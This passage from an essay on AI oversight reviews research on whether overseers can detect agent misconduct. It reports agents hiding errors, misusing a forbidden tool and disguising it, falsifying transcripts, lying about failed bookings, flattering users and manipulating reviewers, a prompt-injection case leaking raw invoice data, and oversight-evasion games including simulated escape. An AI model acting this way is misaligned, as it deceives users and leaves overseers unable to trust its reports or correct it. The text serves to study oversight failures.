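Lang and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, in which the training method accounts for what the evaluator believes when she sees each log. In four test cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy, the adjusted method chose the right one in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had been hiding errors, so her feedback could not show that she disliked the hiding. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further, but its guarantee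 fails if the assumed model of the evaluator's beliefs does not cover her real ones. *RLHS* (2025) addresses a different problem, in which people mispredict how a model's answer will affect them after the conversation has ended.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small language models with rewards that depended only on outcomes. In one task, the models could search for answers to questions, and they also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers. All three used the forbidden tool less than 1% of the time before training and at least 99.7% of the time afterwards. After training, they also presented the answer as if it had come from an ordinary web search in about 5% to 15% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had no reason to object.

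On Li and colleagues' role-playing task, this training raised deception from 88% to 93% for one model, but lowered it from 81% to 77% for another and from 69% to 31% for the third. These figures don't support their claim that the training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks. Training on outcomes can therefore make hidden misconduct almost universal, but it doesn't always do so.

What a model expects the grader to reward may also affect how honestly it reports. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers taught some copies of a model that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. This made little difference to how often a version from early in reinforcement learning fabricated reports, but a much larger difference for a later version. This suggests that the later version's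 honesty depended more on what it expected the grader to reward.

### When every step looks permitted

Many agents ask for permission before they send a file or change a setting. The user has to answer, so nobody needs to interpret her silence, but she may still have too little information to answer well. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor note containing malicious instructions and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

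Nothing in the request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The user can see the problem only if she knows that the file contains raw rows and connects this with her original instruction. A short prompt naming the file and the recipient probably meets the professional standard, since it includes the usual information, but it fails the individual standard because this user had said exactly what she did not want sent.

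Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of asking for permission on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 assigned to each interface. Each volunteer decided whether to approve six safe and six unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total. The first interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant earlier steps and described their combined effect. In the invoice case, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the user's rule.

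| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

With the short description, participants approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Adding information accounted for 22.5 points of the total fall of about 31 percentage points in unsafe approvals. The rest came from organising the same information differently, though this effect is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the Consent Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the full log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase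 of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. They did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

Participants also became slightly less willing to approve safe requests as they saw more information, so part of the improvement may reflect greater caution. But their overall accuracy rose from 68.3% with the short description to 80.8% with the ledger. If one request in ten were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, about 6.3% of the requests they approved would be unsafe with the short description, and about 3.0% with the ledger. Real users might do worse, because they would see unsafe requests less often than the participants did.

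Even when they could see the whole log, participants approved almost a third of the unsafe requests. The log contained the facts they needed, but they had to find them and work out how they fitted together. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with the ledger and seven of 30 with the log.

The log and the ledger are also only as reliable as the records they are based on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board although they were meant to be isolated from one another. Investigators could read the messages and the agents' transcripts afterwards, but agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts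 that METR evaluated. OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope, so these findings do not show what OpenAI's staff could see at the time.

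## Understanding: behaviour the overseer sees but cannot judge

Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study approved unsafe requests even when they had a full log. Doctors know this problem well, and researchers have measured for decades how often people misunderstand what they are told.

### What trial participants take in

Appelbaum and colleagues, who had interviewed psychiatric patients, named the therapeutic misconception in 1982. People who have it mistake research for treatment. Researchers still had no consistent definition of it in 2007, according to Henderson, Churchill and colleagues in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*. *Reducing therapeutic misconception* (2017) describes some of its forms. A participant may believe that doctors will adjust the treatment to her needs, when the trial assigns drugs at random and limits changes to the dose. Or she may not realise that the trial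 exists to advance knowledge rather than to help her.

A participant can also know all this and still expect too much benefit or too little risk. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) reports that Horng and Grady call this error therapeutic misestimation. People who supervise software can make both mistakes. A user who thinks that passing a few tests proves a program correct has misunderstood what tests are. Another user may know that tests miss bugs but guess that they miss 1% when they miss 20%. Telling the second user the true figure would correct his mistake, but it might mean little to the first.

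*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015) pools studies that tested participants' understanding. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, 70% understood the study's purpose and 63% knew that it compared treatments. About 62% did not have the therapeutic misconception. Only 55% could name at least one risk (95% interval 43% to 65%). Some of the others may have understood the risks at first and forgotten them by the time a researcher asked. *The reality of informed consent* (2021), a review, concludes that only a small minority of patients clearly understood every aspect of what they agreed to.

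The participants understood their right to leave better than the risks that might have made them want to. Someone supervising an AI agent could easily be in the same position, knowing how to stop the agent but not recognizing when they should.

### How much understanding consent needs

Few ethicists react to such figures by demanding that trials stop. *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* describes a panel of experts who agreed on a list of facts people must understand before taking part in biobank research, which uses stored samples. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand everything on the list, even after going over it again. For several facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who had not understood them.

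Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp think of consent as autonomous authorisation, which requires substantial understanding, including of the facts a person would consider relevant to her decision. If a side effect would matter to her, she has to know about it.

Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, defend their much lower standard, under which a person need only know that she is consenting, how to refuse and what she is agreeing to. A patient who thinks a doctor wants to "draw" his blood by sketching it has not agreed to a needle. But a patient doesn't need an accurate picture of the procedure. In one of their cases, Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines an ordinary syringe and would have refused if he had looked at the much larger needle. Millum and Bromwich argue that context determines what "needle" covers.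 Here it covers medical needles but not gramophone needles, which suggests that Vincent has consented to the large one.

Their harder case is Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and joins an early vaccine trial that is very unlikely to help him. His oncologist explains the risks carefully. When she asks a week later whether they worry him, he replies that he is sure the vaccine is safe, because she is a doctor. His consent is invalid by Faden and Beauchamp's standard but seems valid under Millum and Bromwich's conditions, provided he knew he was agreeing to injections of an experimental vaccine.

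Keren and Lev (2022), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think instead that a patient who understands poorly can still give valid consent if he knows this and withholds judgement accordingly. Miguel would fail this test because he is certain about something he has not understood. A patient who said "I can't follow these risks, and I have no opinion about them, but I want to go ahead" would pass.

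Suppose a hospital manager who cannot program lets an agent rewrite the software that schedules operations. The new version sometimes books two patients into one theatre when surgeons swap shifts. The manager would care about this, so on Faden and Beauchamp's view she has not properly authorised the rewrite unless she understands that it could happen. She would have to learn more or bring in someone who can read the code. Millum and Bromwich would accept her authorisation if she knows what the agent will change and how to refuse. Keren and Lev would let her go ahead as long as she recognises that she cannot judge the code.

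A manager who has validly given permission may still be unable to tell good code from bad. In that case, her silence is no evidence that the program works. If she meets Keren and Lev's condition, she has also deliberately formed no opinion of the code. A company that records her silence as a favourable review misreports it.

### The toddler and the noisy human

The off-switch game begins with a human who always knows whether the robot's plan is good, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider humans who do not. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. Even if something were wrong with the car's driving, a toddler could hardly work out what it was or respond sensibly.

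To study less extreme cases, they model a human who makes random errors. She permits an action worth U to her with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how unreliable the overseer is. At β = 0 she always decides correctly, and as β grows her choices approach a coin toss. The table shows the results when a bad action is worth −2, a good one +2, and 10% of actions are bad.

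| β | Chance she permits a bad action | Chance she permits a good action | Probability of a bad action once she has permitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 98% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% | 8.3% |

At β = 10, her permission barely changes the initial 10%, so she is a poor safeguard. She also blocks nearly half of the good actions.

If the human is unreliable enough, the robot gains nothing by waiting for her. In the earlier example of an action worth either +10 or −20, acting at once was worth 1 on average and waiting for a rational human was worth 7. The value of waiting falls to about 4.4 when β = 10 and about 0.97 when β = 100, where the robot does slightly better by ignoring her. This does not show that the robot deserves to be trusted. The toddler's car should ignore the toddler because it drives well, but a badly designed car could be just as confident.

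The formula probably overestimates an overseer judging work beyond her skill, because it assumes she rarely makes large mistakes. At β = 10, she permits an action worth −50 less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to describe someone who errs mainly when little is at stake, but greater danger doesn't make a fault easier to recognise. A single wrong line in an encryption program can expose every customer's data and still look correct to someone who doesn't know cryptography.

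### People checking work they cannot fully follow

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, to test whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used RLHF to train two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

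People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a passage was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

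| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on answers of this kind | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely improved at the tasks. If a rejection counts as an objection, the objection rate fell from about 70% to 52% for programs, and from 59% to about 35% for the reading model trained on predicted verdicts. The reading model's evaluators made the wrong decision on 58.5% of answers overall, which is worse than chance.

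The students stayed careful, spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model and writing slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some of these programs passed every test the students wrote, whereas wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test.

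The programming result depends on an unusual reward. Wen and colleagues had seen in a pilot study that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest, and it unsurprisingly learned to pass simple tests. The reading model was trained on chatbot users' preferences, which is closer to ordinary practice, and the effect was just as large. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be the approval signal rather than further training itself.

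People also miss errors that training has not helped to hide. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks participants had to run before submitting it. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read and edit the code, question the agent and try their own examples.

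They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The researchers also traced where each attempt had stopped.

| Stage reached | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| The checking concerned a relevant requirement of the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
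| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more in other ways. In one task, the agent's function for adding up a customer's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero. In five attempts, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant.

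Nearly every participant checked something, so a supervisor who looked only at activity would have thought the code was well reviewed. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another task. These rates depend on which defects the researchers planted, so they are weak evidence of how often programmers miss the errors that agents make on their own.

### Whether overseers know what they have missed

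Keren and Lev's condition could still protect an overseer who understands poorly, if she realises that she does. She could then ask for help or tell the company not to count her silence. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence that each solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it.

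Participants' confidence in the silent-defect tasks hardly changed after they saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done. In the second round they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence. When the same person caught one defect and missed another, they usually rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

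A clearer display does not necessarily help people recognise what they have missed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-search agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second, participants tried several summaries of the agent's work. With a flowchart of its steps, they recognised only 39% of the wrong answers. They often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65%, although they did different tasks with each design.

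The researchers therefore built an interface around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each, and compared it with a plain record of the agent's steps. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong.

| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
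| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. With either interface, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers and objected to the rest, about 54%, but with the new interface they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that rows of green ticks may have contributed, since the interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded meeting it.

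These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% interval for the effect on confidence runs from almost nothing to a very large increase, and the interval for speed is consistent with no effect. But the study does not support the hope that a tidier display alone will make people catch more errors.

People may also lack a firm judgement to be confident in. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice on the next page. In a fifth of the trials, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as the worker's choice. Workers failed to detect 91% of these swaps, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. One worker chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for its accurate information.

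The page showed only one answer, so some workers may have forgotten which they had picked. Others may have noticed and kept quiet. Wu points out that this makes no difference to training, because a platform that records only labels gets the same data from a worker who notices and says nothing as from one who is fooled. Wu also trained models to predict preferences from deliberately corrupted labels. The models' preference for the better answers halved in strength only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. The usual accuracy measure changed little, so a developer who watched only that measure could miss the damage.

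### The gap between overseer and model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts people as overseeing AI research only to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. This gap may widen if models improve while their overseers' skills stay the same.

Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggests that an overseer's skill matters. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Even the advanced group missed more than four in ten. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study. Knowing Python seems to have helped, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

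*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied the gap with AI models on both sides. It uses four games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In one, a model hides a harmful feature in a program that the overseer has to find. In another, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer judges which is right. The paper measures skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Two players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below her opponent wins about one game in eleven.

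They assume that a model cannot play a game at all below some level of general ability. Above that level, its rating rises linearly with its general ability until it plays as well as anyone can. The slope may differ between attacker and overseer. In the game with hidden code, attackers gained more from greater general ability than overseers did. In the debates, the judges improved while the debaters' ratings stayed flat.

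The researchers then calculated how often oversight would succeed in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. With 400 points of general ability between the first overseer and the last model, the whole chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% with hidden code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates fall further for stronger models.

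These percentages do not apply directly to human overseers, because all the players were AI models. The attackers were also instructed to evade oversight, unlike an agent that makes a mistake. Stronger attackers did better with hidden code mainly because more of their harmful features worked, and those that worked were no harder to spot. The comparison between games is more useful because it suggests that the same gap in ability can matter much less when the task favours the overseer, for example when an opponent has a reason to point out the other side's errors.

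Companies sometimes assume that their staff can judge the model behaviour they see. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that its models could not covertly pursue goals of their own. The reviewers object that the argument assumes, without demonstrating, that AI systems inside the company will be overseen at least as effectively as human employees. One reason they doubt this is that a model may be superhuman at some narrow skill, which makes its work harder for an overseer to understand.

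### Judging only the results

A sceptic could reply that overseers rarely need to understand how something works. Few bus passengers could explain how the engine works, but they know whether they have reached their stop. If an agent produces the right result, the overseer may not need to follow its reasoning.

An overseer who doesn't understand how an agent works can still judge it by its results if she can check them herself, they appear soon and she can undo them. Suppose an agent sorts a user's holiday photographs into folders by year. She can open a few folders, see whether the pictures belong there and move them back if they don't. If she looks and doesn't object, her silence is decent evidence that the photographs were sorted correctly, even though she knows nothing about the program that sorted them. Some results can be checked even when nobody involved can follow the reasoning, such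 as a proof that a computer can verify.

Other results are no easier to judge than the work behind them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to use the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. A wrong sum of money looks much like a right one. Participants could have looked up the prices and done the calculation themselves, but that would have left little reason to use the agent.

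Results are less useful for oversight when they come late, even if they eventually become obvious. A payroll program that underpays pension contributions may run for years before an employee asks about it, and every month without a complaint looks like success. Some results cannot be undone, such as a wrong dose a nurse has already given. An overseer who looks only at the result can also miss harm done along the way. An agent may deliver a perfect report after copying confidential records to a public server.

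Overseers need some understanding of a task to know which kind it is. Experienced developers often assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants against this assumption in their study's instructions, but one participant still explained afterwards that they had run some test cases and the required checks, "and when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

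## Manipulation: models that shape the overseer's judgement

An overseer can see what an agent did, understand it, and still be talked out of objecting. In the earlier example of a coding agent that deletes a test, suppose the user asks about the deletion. The agent replies that the test was obsolete, that any experienced developer would have removed it, and that her question shows good instincts, so she drops the matter. If the test was obsolete, the agent has corrected her mistake, but otherwise it has talked her out of a valid objection.

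### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2012) describes the standard way of sorting influence in bioethics, which comes from a 1986 book by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. Rational persuasion works by reason and argument. Coercion works by threats of harm that a person cannot resist. Manipulation covers everything in between, such as slanting information, flattery, guilt and threats a person could resist. A doctor who shows a patient the evidence for a drug is persuading him. If she lets him see that she will be upset if he refuses, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, that would count as manipulation under their scheme, even though she has told him nothing false.

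According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most medical ethicists think that manipulation undermines consent, usually because it interferes with autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts this explanation, because a manipulator doesn't take the choice away and typically relies on the other person to make it. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because of this reliance, which turns a person's own reasoning against her. A patient whose doctor has misled him about the risks of an operation may weigh them carefully and still reach the decision the doctor wanted. If his agreement authorised the operation, the doctor could give herself permission by choosing what he believes.

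Philosophers disagree about which influences are manipulative. Some define manipulation as hidden influence or trickery, which fits Iago's treatment of Othello. Others define it as pressure, which fits a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Both can silence an overseer. Trickery makes her think that nothing is wrong. Under pressure, she may still think something is wrong but find it too unpleasant to say so, for example because a chatbot answers every correction with a long, hurt-sounding apology.

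The hardest cases to classify are mild. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a doctor who leaves nothing out of a prognosis but puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end, so that the whole sounds more hopeful. Similarly, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Some defenders of such framing say that it cannot be manipulative, because a doctor has to put something first. The entry gives the counterexample of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

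Blumenthal-Barby thinks the word "manipulation" settles very little. She would rather ask whether the influence blocks or burdens a person's options, whether he knows about it and understands how it works, what he would think of it if he did, and what he could reasonably expect from the relationship. A patient probably expects some kindness from his doctor and might well approve of the hopeful ordering. He would have more reason to mind if he were deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy and the doctor wanted him to say yes.

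An agent can order its report in the same way. It might open with "All 40 tests pass", mention the deleted test in the sixth paragraph, and end with "Ready to release". The report discloses everything, but the user is reading it to decide whether to object, and she would probably mind if she knew that the agent chose the order to keep her from objecting.

### How selection produces manipulation without intent

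Manipulators usually want something, and it is unclear whether a language model does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever leads more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. The algorithm could keep a version that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation. Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate someone by wanting a result and being reckless about how they get it. Michael Klenk defines manipulation partly by a disregard for whether the influence shows people good reasons. One could instead blame the designer for taking too little care. When interpreting an overseer's silence, the effect matters more than whether it is called manipulation, and simple selection can produce that effect.

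A hypothetical company trains an agent in rounds and reinforces whatever draws no complaint. Users complain about 10% of the agent's tasks when it admits its failures (behaviour A) and 3% when it hides them (behaviour B). Each round multiplies a behaviour's weight by its share of tasks without a complaint, which is 0.90 for A and 0.97 for B. If the two start equally common, B is (0.97/0.90)⁵⁰, or about 42, times as common as A after 50 rounds.

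| Rounds of training | Share of behaviour B | Tasks that draw a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 68% | 5.2% |
| 25 | 87% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 98% | 3.2% |

Suppose also that 20% of tasks fail under either behaviour and that users complain only about failures. The company sees complaints fall by half. The agent fails as often as before, but it now hides nearly all of its failures instead of half.

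These numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated. It usually rewards correct answers too, and may penalise detected lies. But the agent in the example doesn't need a plan, or any idea of what its users believe.

### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on approval has this effect. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now long outdated model, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

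In one setting, a user asks for help booking a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to cast doubt on whether the user should book.

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The filter acted as a second overseer, and training favoured the harmful behaviour it missed.

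In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. Williams and colleagues made 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from clues in their background descriptions, and gave harmful encouragement only to the gameable users. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (pleasing people at the expense of accuracy). Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved models' scores on such tests but did little to reduce their harmful behaviour.

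These experiments show that training can raise approval by making a model worse. Because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, the experiments do not show how often real people reward a model for misleading them. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

A milder failure occurred in a real product the following year. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.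 In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

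The trial shows approval of a model that OpenAI soon judged unacceptable, but it does not show that the model changed what people believed. OpenAI's account gives no figures for the ratings. User feedback also partly worked, since it was among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem that Sunday and began a full rollback the next day. But this flattery was conspicuous, and a very large number of people saw it. A subtler change might not have drawn enough complaints for anyone to notice.

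### How users rate conversations that mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements with the AI's, or lead her to hand over decisions that ought to reflect her own values.

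Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often it agreed with something the user already suspected, for example by replying "CONFIRMED" to someone who thought that colleagues or government agents were stalking him.

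Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings were still better than average. Ratings were much worse when users had acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that were not their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Regret gives users a reason to complain that they lack while they still believe a falsehood. The method may account for part of this difference, because the classifier used expressions of regret to recognise actions that went against a user's values.

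This is evidence about approval and, in some conversations, about changed belief, but not direct evidence about silence, because the sample left out everyone who gave no rating. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some may have wanted to be told what to do, which isn't always a mistake.

Users' silence does limit the study's estimates of actual distortion. In the larger sample, the researchers found signs of actual belief distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but they could detect these only if the user wrote something revealing in the same conversation. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regretted following Claude's advice a week later may never have come back to say so.

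They also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers during training, would give disempowering answers higher scores. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the one that scored highest on a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. Users' ratings therefore favoured these conversations, while the preference model's scores did not encourage or discourage them much.

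### Experiments on persuasion

Political experiments measure changed belief more directly, because researchers can ask people's opinions before and after they talk to an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements about British political issues on a percentage scale, and the AI tried to move them towards a position chosen in advance. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than a written message from the same model. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points (52%). These figures imply that a message moved people by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

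Covert persuasion can be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. The researchers estimate that eight weeks of hidden persuasion would change support in a vote by about 1 percentage point. The analysis included 2,566 people, and the 95% interval ran from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers also gave 1,406 people a single open conversation with an AI that argued against their existing view. This conversation moved them 0.49 points on a five-point scale, ten times as far as the hidden persuasion, and would change support in a vote by about 21 percentage points.

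Objecting is an action, so it also matters whether AI can change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on both political attitudes and behaviour. But the participants were discussing politics, not supervising the AI, so the results don't show how often an agent could talk an overseer out of a justified objection to its own work.

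### When influence is legitimate

Critics of this worry can say that all communication influences people, and that an agent's explanations are supposed to change its overseer's mind. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed many defects without any steering, and a good explanation might have helped them. An agent that stayed silent to avoid influencing people would be harder to oversee.

Claudia Mills's account of manipulation, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps separate the two kinds of influence. She writes that for a manipulator, "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one." An explanation is useful to an overseer if it convinces her when the agent is right but not when it is wrong.

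Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are unacceptable. Before hearing any explanation, the overseer would object to 60% of the unacceptable actions and 20% of the acceptable ones. By the earlier formula for silence as evidence, an action she lets pass has a 5.3% chance of being unacceptable. Now suppose the agent's explanations change her mind only when her objection is mistaken, so that she objects to 5% of the acceptable actions and still to 60% of the unacceptable ones. The chance falls to 4.5%. A more persuasive agent might instead talk her out of three-quarters of all her objections, right or wrong. She would then object to 5% of the acceptable actions but only 15% of the unacceptable ones, and the chance would rise to 9.0%. In both cases she objects less and probably feels better informed.

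Another objection is that the measured effects are often small. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion barely affected anyone, severe disempowerment potential appears in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and Anthropic's preference model didn't favour it. These findings give good reason to doubt that chatbots routinely control what their users think.

They are less reassuring about oversight, because people can hear about basic income from newspapers, friends and politicians, whereas the user of a coding agent may know only what the agent has told her about its work. Selection can also compound small differences. If hiding failures lowered complaints only from 10% to 9%, behaviour B in the earlier example would make up 63% of the total after 50 rounds and more than 99% after 500. This assumes steady pressure in one direction, which a company could cancel out by also rewarding honest reports.

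### Would the influencer be willing to disclose it?

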